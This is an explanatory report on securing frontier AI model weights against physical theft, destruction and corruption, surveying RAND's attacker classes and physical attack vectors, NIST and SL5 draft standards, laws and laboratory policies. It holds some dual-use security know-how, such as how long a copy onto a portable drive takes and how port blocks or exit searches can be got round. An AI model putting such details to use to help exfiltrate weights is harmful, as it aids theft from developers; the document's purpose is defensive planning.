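# Protecting AI model weights from physical theft and destruction

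## What model weights are and how they could be stolen or destroyed

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A large language model turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result into a prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word). The model's designers choose its architecture, meaning the number of layers and how they connect, before training begins. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps over an enormous body of text until the predictions are good. The developer saves the weights as a file, and anyone who has that file and the code to run it has the model.

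Someone could steal a copy of such a file, or destroy the copies so that the owner no longer has a working model. Theft has received most of the attention so far. Much of the public discussion starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024). It describes who might steal the weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) and by what routes.

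### What a thief gains

A model's weights are the product of expensive computing power, data, and expertise. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and, to use the stolen weights, needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might infer it from how the weights are laid out. In 2024, RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a US cent per thousand tokens. At about four tokens for every three words, a million words of output would cost less than $7.

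The cost of the final training run probably understates what a thief saves by stealing the weights, because the thief also avoids the cost of failed experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting know-how, gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The company reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

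Stolen weights lose value with age. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace held and computing prices stayed the same, a rival could match a model that took $100 million of computing to train for about $12.5 million two years later. Weights are therefore most worth stealing when the model is new, or when the thief could not have trained a comparable one at any price.

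A developer's other assets differ from the weights. Training data often come from the public web or commercial brokers, so the developer never had sole control of them. Many staff need to know the architecture, and it contains little enough information for an engineer to memorize. Know-how is scattered across code, documents, conversations and memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability", but they think some techniques are worth more than any single model, because a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply a stolen technique can use it to improve every later model they build. They add that the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

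Weights are nonetheless easier to guard. They form one large digital object, and most people who work with a model need its outputs but don't need to read the file. This is partly why RAND focused on weights.

Theft also removes the owner's control over how the model is used. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, observed that people can run openly published weights on their own or rented machines, where the developer is less able to monitor use and misuse. The same is true of stolen weights, and the owner cannot recall a copy. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. If a developer has deliberately published a model's weights, guarding particular copies against theft serves no purpose.

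### One set of weights, from checkpoint to backup

Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters. Its size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight:

| Bits per parameter | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10¹² × 16 ÷ 8 | 2 TB |
| 8 | 10¹² × 8 ÷ 8 | 1 TB |
| 4 | 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 | 0.5 TB |

Storing each weight in fewer bits makes it less precise. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a general shift from 32-bit and 64-bit formats to 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit ones, which speed up training, reduce the load on memory and save power. Smaller formats also shrink the file that a thief has to move. RAND counted the size of frontier models, already in the terabytes in 2024, as an advantage for the defender, since large copies are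 easier to notice and block. Storing the example model at 4 bits weakens that advantage by making the file three quarters smaller than at 16 bits, though it also reduces the model's quality somewhat.

Training produces the first copies of the weights. Hardware in a large AI data centre fails daily and sometimes hourly, and Guo and Tomlinson note that one failed machine can halt a run of several weeks. The training software therefore saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which it can resume. Each checkpoint of the example model takes up at least 2 TB at 16 bits per weight, and one from late in the run may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

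Checkpoints go to storage, which has several layers. Fast drives inside the servers hold what the machines need immediately, and shared file systems serve many machines together. Object storage sits behind these layers. It is a large, relatively cheap pool that keeps each item whole under its own identifier and supports just two operations, putting an item in and getting it out. Guo and Tomlinson mention backups as one suitable use.

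To run the model, servers load the weights from storage into high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory packaged with the accelerator. An accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processor (GPU), that does the model's arithmetic. It reads the weights for every token it produces, so they stay in this memory while the model is running. Two terabytes is more than one accelerator can hold, so the software splits the weights among many accelerators, which are joined by high-speed links and work as one machine.

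By this stage, copies of the weights exist in several places. RAND considered five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, a public online service, and a customer's premises. It also warned of copies that the security team has lost track of, such as a researcher's temporary copy that became permanent or checkpoints left over from training.

Encryption protects the weights during parts of this journey. Encryption at rest scrambles them in storage, so a stolen drive is useless without the key. Encryption in transit protects them while they cross a network. Encryption in use protects them while the accelerator works on them. This is one aim of confidential computing, a set of hardware features that keep data encrypted or isolated from the host machine during processing.

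RAND cautioned that encryption alone will not stop an attacker who gains physical access to the machine. The attacker can leave behind a device or program that waits until an authorised user unlocks the data.

### Theft, destruction and corruption

After a theft, the owner still has the weights and the model runs as before, so the owner may never find out. If the weights are destroyed, the owner will notice as soon as a machine tries to load them, and can recover only if a good copy survives elsewhere. Corruption changes the weights but leaves the file in place. The model may still answer, but SecurityWeek, a trade publication, warned that altered weights can make a model's output wrong and, at the extreme, useless or dangerous.

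Security engineers call the properties at stake confidentiality, availability and integrity. Interrupting the service and losing the weights both affect availability, but they are different problems. Guo and Tomlinson point out that an attack on a data centre's power or cooling can stop the service. If the drive holding the weights is undamaged, the file is still there when the power returns.

Keeping more copies of the weights makes theft easier and destruction harder, because a thief needs only one copy and will look for the worst guarded, while a saboteur who wants the owner to lose the model has to reach all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of reaching any given copy, each independently of the others. With three copies, the chance of reaching at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, while the chance of reaching all three is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. With a single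 copy, both figures would be 10 per cent. In practice, the chances are rarely independent, because one stolen administrator account or one fire may reach several copies at once. Even so, an owner who deletes spare copies to make theft harder also makes sabotage easier. Extra copies may not protect against corruption, because an automatic backup will copy damaged weights too.

### Who might attack, and by what routes

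RAND assessed the routes to theft by interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and insider-threat research, and combining their views with published evidence. It sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC), based on the resources behind a single operation. Attackers in each class can do everything that those in lower classes can.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | What they start with |
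|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal tools, no access |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or, for an insider, fewer resources but real access |
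| OC4, standard operations by leading state institutions | 100, in varied professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

RAND matched these classes with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attackers of the same number.

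The report then lists 38 attack vectors, meaning routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code (4 vectors)
- compromising credentials, such as passwords (4)
- undermining the access control system itself (4)
- bypassing the main security system, for instance through a forgotten copy (3)
- attacks specific to AI (5)
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps (3)
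- unauthorised physical access (7)
- supply chain attacks (3)
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion (5)

RAND listed an attack vector if there was evidence of real-world use, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts said they knew of secret cases. Two of the AI-specific vectors don't require access to the weights file. In model extraction, an attacker works out weights from the model's answers to many queries, and in distillation, the attacker trains a new model to imitate those answers.

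The experts scored feasibility from 1 to 5 for every pairing of vector and class. Each score covers a 20-point range in the chance of success, from up to 20 per cent for a 1 to more than 80 per cent for a 5. RAND gathered first estimates, showed the experts the tentative results and revised them, and then held workshops where the experts could debate. The published scores are rounded and not strict averages. Some experts gave only ranges or comments, and most commented on a minority of the vectors.

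Each score refers to a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary security, so a well-guarded laboratory should be harder to attack successfully. Success means making real progress towards the weights, which may fall well short of stealing them. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If each operation has a 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of five independent operations succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though not all against the same target.

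### The seven physical vectors

| Vector | What it involves | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | Reaching a server by intrusion, by pretence, or through work such as cleaning | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Malicious placement of portable devices | Leaving a device where staff may plug it in | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Physical access to devices in other locations | Reaching a laptop or phone at home, in a hotel or at a border | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
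| Evasion of physical access control systems | Defeating digital locks, cameras or alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | Extracting secrets from chips built to resist tampering | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | Entry by a trained team prepared to use violence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | Seizure of a facility by armed forces | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

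RAND gives precedents from other fields. Attackers posing as overnight janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank. In Chicago, thieves incapacitated a data centre's guard and took server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers forced their way into data centres across the country. These cases show that the routes exist, but none of these people was after model weights, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone would use such routes to steal or destroy weights.

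In the table, amateurs and lone professionals are unlikely to succeed by any physical route except the planted device. The score for direct access rises from 1 to 3 at OC3, probably because that class includes employees who already have a badge. The last four vectors score 1 for the first three classes and are feasible only for states. Nine of the 38 vectors in RAND's table follow this pattern (eight according to its text), so nearly half of the routes open only to states are physical. A company that plans only for criminals could reasonably ignore all of them, but it would then be exposed to attack by a state.

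RAND's low score for military takeover reflects both how likely an attacker is to succeed and how likely it is to go ahead, given the cost and risk. RAND judged that a state's forces would not find a data centre especially hard to seize, but that the enormous cost and likely retaliation would deter them. In a war, those deterrents could disappear, so the low score may not apply.

The physical scores are also among the least settled. RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual access to networks. They also agreed less about states than about weaker attackers. Opinions on model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Some experts held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to reach them falls to the low tens, which others thought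 unnecessary or unworkable. They agreed more about insiders, whom they generally regarded as a significant source of risk. It seems safer to rely on the order of the physical scores than on any single figure. The figures for states may be too low, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

RAND considered only theft, copying and imitation. It called integrity and availability important but left them out, so no score in its report measures how easily an attacker could destroy or corrupt the weights. The 2026 follow-up by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keeps the five classes of attacker and raises the number of attack vectors to 44, but it is about the theft and leakage of know-how. RAND's theft scores are a poor guide to the risk of destruction. It gives an armed break-in a 2 for a standard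 state operation as a step towards stealing weights. A team that came only to wreck the servers would probably succeed more often because it would not have to get any data out, but it would have to wreck the servers at every site that held a copy.

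## Listing the copies and choosing a level of protection

A thief will look for the worst-guarded copy of the weights, so a defender has to know about every copy. The first step is to list every place that holds the weights, even briefly or in part. Each entry records where the copy is, who can reach it, and who holds the key that decrypts it.

### What goes into the inventory

For the example model (one trillion parameters, 2 TB at 16 bits), an inventory might begin like this:

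| Copy | Location | Key holder | People with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Shared file system, then object storage | The training team's key service | Training engineers, storage administrators |
| Serving replicas | Accelerator memory, often with a file on the server's own drive | The serving system, which unlocks the weights when it starts | Operations staff, anyone who can run code on the servers |
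| Backups | A second site or an offline store | Ideally someone who does not administer the live copies | Backup administrators, staff at the site |
| Cloud partners' copies | The partner's data centre | Developer, partner or both, depending on the contract | The partner's staff as well as the developer's |
| Staff machines | Workstations, laptops, a researcher's test server | The user | The user, and anyone who takes the machine |
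| Drives awaiting repair or disposal | A shelf, a loading bay, a manufacturer's repair centre | Whoever held it when the drive was in service | Technicians, couriers, recyclers |

Checkpoints can make up most of the list. If the training software saves one every six hours during a 60-day run, it produces 240 of them, totaling at least 480 TB. Few are useful to the developer once training ends, but any from the last weeks of the run would be useful to a thief. Each checkpoint the developer keeps needs a named owner and a deletion date.

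The last column should include people who never open the file. Guo and Tomlinson describe a small management processor on each server's motherboard that lets administrators restart the machine, change its firmware and control how it boots, all independently of the operating system. Anyone who can log in to that processor has a way to reach the weights. Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as insiders, so the accounts those agents use belong on the list too.

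Copies held by cloud partners are harder to record because the developer can't inspect everything itself. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust problem in shared data centres. The model's owner wants to protect the weights, the users want to keep their data private, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from either. One proposed remedy is to tie the weights to particular machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE meant to do this. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips, so it doesn't yet prove that a developer could rely on the method.

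The row for staff machines should be empty. At its second security level and above, RAND expects the organisation to store weights only on servers and to monitor copies across its network. The row is still worth keeping because someone then has to check that it is empty. The check can start from storage records and access logs. Guo and Tomlinson recommend keeping a history of who has used each model and which versions exist, and any copy that appears in that history but not in the inventory needs explaining.

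RAND also advises moving all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, which it calls a prerequisite for many other controls. This makes the weights harder to steal, but also easier to destroy if the systems share a building or an administrator.

### How many copies to keep

Two formulas put figures on this conflict for any number of copies. Suppose that over a year an attacker has a probability *q* of stealing any given copy and a probability *d* of destroying it, and that what happens to one copy has no bearing on the others. With *n* copies:

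P(theft) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

P(total loss) = dⁿ

The table uses 1 per cent for *q* and 10 per cent for *d*. Its last column adds a 1 per cent chance that a shared cause destroys every copy.

| Copies | Theft of at least one | Total loss, copies independent | Total loss, with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.001% | 1.0% |
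| 10 | 9.6% | almost zero | 1.0% |

Each extra copy raises the risk of theft by about one percentage point and cuts the risk of total loss by a factor of ten. The second and third copies therefore remove most of the risk of total loss, while a tenth adds to the risk of theft with almost no benefit.

The best number of copies depends on how much worse theft would be than total loss, or the reverse. If both would cost the owner the same, two copies give the lowest expected cost, and three are almost as good. If total loss would be ten times as costly, three copies are best. If theft would be ten times as costly, one copy is slightly better than two, though few owners would accept a one-in-ten chance of losing the model. Nobody has published measured values of *q* or *d* for model weights, so these figures only illustrate the method. Still, the best number stays between one and three over a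 hundredfold range of relative cost, which suggests that an owner with dozens of copies has them for convenience.

An encrypted backup on a disconnected drive should be much harder to steal than a file on a busy server. If the live copy has a 1 per cent chance of theft and each of two backups has a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 1.2 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for three live copies. Serving replicas add to the risk of theft but do little to protect against loss, because the contents of accelerator memory are lost when the power goes out. An owner with three stored copies and 20 serving replicas, each with a 1 per cent chance of theft, would have about a 21 per cent chance of having at least one stolen, but only as much protection against loss as the three stored copies give.

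The last column of the table matters most for planning. With a shared cause of probability *s*, the chance of total loss becomes s + (1 − s)dⁿ, which cannot fall below *s*. If *s* is 1 per cent, an owner with a hundred copies still has a 1 per cent chance of losing them all. Reducing *s* to 0.1 per cent would cut the chance of losing all three copies from 1.1 to 0.2 per cent.

A key system is an obvious shared cause of loss. If every copy is encrypted and one system holds all the keys, an attacker who wipes that system in effect destroys every copy without touching a drive. The risk is greater under RAND's benchmark for its highest level, which calls for an irrecoverable key policy, meaning that there is no other way to get a key if the normal one fails. Such a policy removes a way in for thieves, but an owner who loses a key also loses whatever it protected. One compromise is to split a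 key among five custodians so that any three can rebuild it. A thief then has to obtain three shares, and the owner can lose two and still recover the key.

Other shared causes include an administrator account that can delete files at every site, and software that every site runs. RAND cites NotPetya, malware that wiped machines at many organisations and caused damage estimated at more than $10 billion. Copies in different cities would not have been independent if they were all on machines vulnerable to it.

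### A thief who destroys what is left

An attacker might want to steal a copy of the weights and then destroy the rest, leaving the owner without the model. This would serve a state that wants both to acquire advanced AI capabilities and to stop a rival from acquiring them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI laboratories against the most capable states, says that such states have strong incentives to do either.

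If theft and destruction are independent, the chance of both is the product of the two formulas:

P(take and destroy) = [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] × dⁿ

With the same figures, that comes to 0.1 per cent for one copy and about 0.003 per cent for three. The formula applies when the thief copies the file and leaves the original behind, so the original still has to be destroyed. If the thief takes the drive instead, that copy is already lost, and the figures rise to 1 per cent for one copy and about 0.03 per cent for three.

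Even the higher figure is probably much too low, because the two events are unlikely to be independent. An intruder who can steal one copy may well have credentials that can delete others. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an attacker takes over an account that can both read the weights and erase every copy. The chance of a combined attack is then at least 1 per cent, more than 300 times the figure for three independent copies.

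If the same person, account or key system appears in every row of the inventory, it could cause the loss of every copy. The owner can reduce this danger by making at least one copy independent of it. In particular, nobody who administers the live copies should be able to delete all the backups. Adding a fourth copy under the same administrator would not reduce the danger.

### Choosing among the security levels

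Once the owner knows what copies exist, they must decide how strongly to protect them. Each of RAND's five levels includes everything required at the levels below it. The table gives examples of what each level adds for the weights themselves.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical, access logs, an established cloud provider's data centre |
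| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, managed keys, guarded data centres, logged visits |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Dedicated storage devices, interfaces that make copying harder, approval by several people, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing when available, four independent layers |
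| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

In RAND's wording, a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers in question, while at SL5 one could plausibly claim that it stops most of them. RAND placed each measure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for feasibility on the route the measure blocks. Protection against a route that only states could manage therefore starts at SL4 or SL5.

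RAND says its levels match security measures to likely results but leave the required result open, and it describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The owner therefore has to decide which attackers to worry about, based on who would want the model, what they could do with it, and how long it will stay valuable. An old model that rivals have already matched may need only SL2. SL2 would be a poor choice for a new commercial model that cost $100 million to train, because it leaves out insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is the lowest level that covers employees. If the model would be useful to a foreign military or intelligence service, the choice is between SL4 and SL5.

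RAND found that cost and effort rise steeply with each level, and that SL4 sacrifices much more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. RAND generally advises putting one level properly in place before spending on the next. But an owner who expects to need several levels within a few years should start early on slow items, such as a new building or custom hardware.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would stop anyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An owner can therefore be fairly confident that SL3 protects better than SL2 against criminals, but has much less basis for judging whether SL5 would work.

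The level the owner chooses has to apply to every copy in the inventory. If the main cluster meets SL4 but a partner's copy meets only SL2, a thief only needs to defeat the SL2 protections. Deleting the weaker copy may be cheaper than bringing it up to standard.

The levels cover little about whether the weights would survive destruction, so the owner has to decide separately how to protect against it. RAND mentions backup and recovery tools only once in its overviews of the five benchmarks, at SL1, under assets other than the weights. At SL5, it advises putting security well ahead of availability, for example by refusing to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. This is reasonable against theft, but a laboratory could reach SL5 and still have no tested way to restore its model.

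### The SL5 Standard

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force set out to turn the idea into requirements. The task force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from AI laboratories, government specialists and data centre operators. Version 0.1 of their standard appeared in March 2026 as a preliminary draft. Its acknowledgements include senior security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the document includes a caveat that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

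The standard is designed for RAND's top class of attacker, with a budget of up to $1 billion. It is mainly intended for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that at that stage, a model is worth more for its work inside the laboratory than for serving customers. This makes strict isolation more practical, because the most valuable copy no longer has to answer requests from the internet.

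The draft contains 43 controls, written as additions to ten of the families in SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Eleven concern systems and communications, nine concern the supply chain, and only three come from the family on physical and environmental protection, though a separate chapter covers the construction of buildings. The draft focuses on requirements that take years to prepare, such as secure facilities and accelerators with new security features, because a laboratory can't add these in a hurry. The goal is for laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft is deliberately incomplete, so a laboratory would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. Later versions are meant to explain how the two sets of controls fit together.

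The standard keeps a model's weights in weight enclaves, each confined to a single facility and with no direct network connection to the others. Any transfer above an enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. A laboratory that wants its 2 TB model at three sites must therefore carry drives between them, and each drive is another copy to list in the inventory until someone erases it.

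The standard lists availability among its aims, alongside confidentiality and integrity, but none of the 43 controls comes from the catalogue's contingency planning family, which covers backups and recovery. A laboratory that followed only the draft would have detailed instructions for preventing theft of its weights, but almost none for recovering them if they were destroyed. The full standard will build on baselines that may fill this gap.

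Thiergart and colleagues leave several questions open. They do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough or would need government help. They doubt that current methods can detect malicious content that a sophisticated attacker has planted in training data. They are also unsure whether any long-distance network link can withstand an attack by a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. If none can, training a model across several sites may become impractical.

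Smaller gaps would make it hard to audit a facility against the draft. It gives no figure for how much data may leave an enclave and doesn't specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. It doesn't settle how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression between protected areas, though a failure in a shared system could defeat the purpose of keeping extra copies. It lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify a facility, but leaves open whether self-certification means much. An owner could use the draft now to plan a building or negotiate with a chip supplier, but it is too early to treat it as a test that a laboratory can pass.

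### NIST's draft on AI data centres

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, NIST SP 800-239, covers a wider range of data centres in less depth. It compares AI data centres with the supercomputers for which NIST already has security guidance, and describes how the threats differ. Its recommendations are general, such as requiring a person's final approval for critical actions and building security into the design from the beginning.

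When compiling an inventory, it helps to divide the data centre into four zones: computing, data storage, access and management. The computing and data storage zones hold weights. The access zone connects the data centre to the outside world and includes machines that move large volumes of data in and out, so copies can remain there too. The management zone holds few weights, if any, but its administrators can reach the other three zones.

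The draft covers only this computing environment. It discusses insider and supply chain threats but leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and personnel to a companion effort. Four of RAND's seven physical routes to the weights start with someone getting into a building or past its locks and guards, so a data centre could follow every recommendation in the draft and still be vulnerable to those four.

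NIST published the draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. The Guo and Tomlinson entry in NIST's publications catalogue lists no later version. The draft acknowledges a lack of established standards and guidelines specific to AI data centres. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), surveys widely used general standards, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, to find where their assumptions about architecture and visibility do not hold for AI. Certification to one of those standards is some evidence of good general practice, but does not show that a company has found and protected every copy of its weights.

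### What laws and company policies require

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to define which attackers they mean to stop, including insiders, and to keep a secure internal register of all devices and locations that store unreleased weights (the inventory described above). A signatory that learns of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including exfiltration of the weights, must make an initial report within five days.

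California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less demanding. It sets no minimum level of security, but large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied a model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it under this rule.

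New York and Illinois have followed with laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The Illinois law requires the developers it covers to adopt safeguards for model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). A weakness of all reporting deadlines is that the developer must first notice the theft.

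The laboratories' policies, which they wrote themselves and can revise, are more specific about attackers. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers directly to RAND's scale. It recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with chemical or biological weapons, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties security controls to its own categories, "High" and "Critical".

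Anthropic has published one of the clearer accounts of the security level it claims to have reached. In May 2025 it announced that its ASL-3 security measures were in effect, under the policy then in force. The measures were designed to protect weights from most attackers, but Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that single out the company from their scope. The claim therefore falls below SL4 and, on a strict reading, also below SL3, which is supposed to cover insiders.

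Little else is public. RAND reported in 2024 that many organisations had already adopted many of its measures, especially those at the lower levels. According to the SL5 Task Force's undated project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier laboratories does not reach SL5, and on the present course probably won't before AI can automate AI research. No developer appears to have published an independent audit that places its security on RAND's scale. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed audit would help attackers. A one-line result from a trusted assessor would reveal much less and still let outsiders compare a laboratory's security with the danger its models pose.

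*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility and not as a private business decision. The decision about copies lends this some support, because a company weighing theft against loss will naturally count the harm to itself, and much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people. But government help can also add risk. RAND warns that laboratories will find it significantly harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a record of using state power for domestic operations. An owner in such a country who accepts state vetting or state guards may be adding names to the last column of the inventory.

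## Keeping weights from being carried out on storage media

Anyone who can read the weights and plug in a drive can walk out of the building with a copy. The copy never crosses the company's outside network connection, so controls on outgoing traffic cannot stop it.

Ordinary drives are large enough to hold the example model's weights. Shops sell portable solid-state drives that hold 4 TB or more, at least twice the model's size at 16 bits per weight, and fingernail-sized microSD cards that hold 2 TB. Some real models of this scale take up much less space. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists about 600 GB of files for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2025. Moonshot stores most of the model's weights at 4 bits and the rest at higher precision, so the total is a little above the 0.5 TB that the example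 model takes up at 4 bits.

### How long a copy takes

Copying time is the file size divided by the transfer rate. A good portable drive writes at about 1 GB/s. A memory card may write at about 0.1 GB/s, and the fastest portable drives at about 3 GB/s.

| Copy | Size | At 100 MB/s | At 1 GB/s | At 3 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model, 16 bits | 2 TB | 5 h 33 min | 33 min | 11 min |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, as published | 0.6 TB | 1 h 40 min | 10 min | 3 min |
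| Example model, 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 1 h 23 min | 8 min | 3 min |

To stop the theft, someone has to notice the copying and reach the thief before they leave the site. At 1 GB/s, an employee who starts copying the 4-bit version at 6:00 p.m. could be in the car park by 6:15. If an analyst doesn't read the alert until the next morning, it will be too late to do more than find out what was taken.

The SL5 draft takes its response times for intruder alarms from US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Guards must respond within five minutes if sensitive material is left outside locked containers, and within 15 minutes if it is kept in approved containers whenever the room is empty. A thief copying at 1 GB/s would get 300 GB in five minutes and 900 GB in 15, so the slower response leaves time for a complete 4-bit copy of the weights. An employee with a valid badge won't set off these alarms,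 so the owner needs a separate alarm on the storage system that alerts someone on duty whenever a person's account reads an unusual amount of data.

The storage system can also delay a thief by limiting how fast each person's account can read data. At 10 MB/s, copying 2 TB takes more than two days. Training and serving systems need full speed, however, so a thief who can use one of their accounts avoids the limit.

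### Encryption, ports, registers and doors

A thief who pulls a drive out of a server doesn't need time to copy the weights. Encryption at rest is the main defence against this kind of theft. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, which lists security controls for each phase of a model's life, recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights.

How well encryption protects the weights depends on where the owner keeps the key. If a chip in the server holds it, someone who takes only the drive can't read the weights, but someone who takes the whole server may have a machine that decrypts the drive when switched on. If the server has to request the key from a service in another building, the owner can refuse requests from a stolen machine. Encryption doesn't stop people with authorised access from stealing the weights, because the software decrypts the file for them and they may then be able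 to copy the decrypted version to another drive.

Administrators can make it harder to copy weights onto a portable drive by turning off a machine's USB ports, blocking the sockets, or setting the machine to accept only registered drives. RAND also recommends letting only authorised users store or transfer weights. An administrator, or malicious code with an administrator's rights, can reverse the software settings, and someone who opens the case can get around the physical blocks. Servers also have bays for replaceable drives, which technicians need to reach.

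Thiergart and colleagues go further in their draft, which allows only tested and signed code to run in weight enclaves and prohibits interactive coding there, so an engineer can't copy the weights by typing a command. The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from Red Zones, its name for the hardened areas around systems that can reach protected information.

A media register lists each drive's serial number, location and contents, and the person responsible for it. Empty drives belong in the register too, because a thief could copy weights onto one. Staff can use the register to find out that a drive is missing, but only when they next count the drives. If they count once a month, they will discover a loss about two weeks late on average. The register doesn't cover drives that employees bring from home.

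Searches at exits can catch that drive. They work best if no storage device may leave without paperwork, because guards then only have to find a device and don't have to judge what is on it. However, a guard could easily miss a memory card hidden in a seam or a wallet. Random searches are weaker still. If guards search one person in five, a thief has at least an 80 per cent chance of getting through, and the thief needs only one trip. Searching everyone who leaves the enclave is probably a better use of guards than searching a sample of staff at the front gate. The SL5 draft's three physical protection controls don't include exit searches, although the existing baselines it builds on may include them.

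An entry vestibule, or mantrap, is a small space between two interlocking doors where the system checks a person before letting them through. The SL5 draft requires one at every entrance and exit of a Red Zone, with more than one form of identification and sensors to detect a second person. This makes it hard to follow a colleague in or use a borrowed badge, but it doesn't stop an authorised person with bad intentions. Vestibules also work only if the other openings are secure. Fire exits have to open in an emergency, and delivery doors have to let whole racks of equipment through, so both need alarms and someone to watch them.

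### Choosing and watching the people with access

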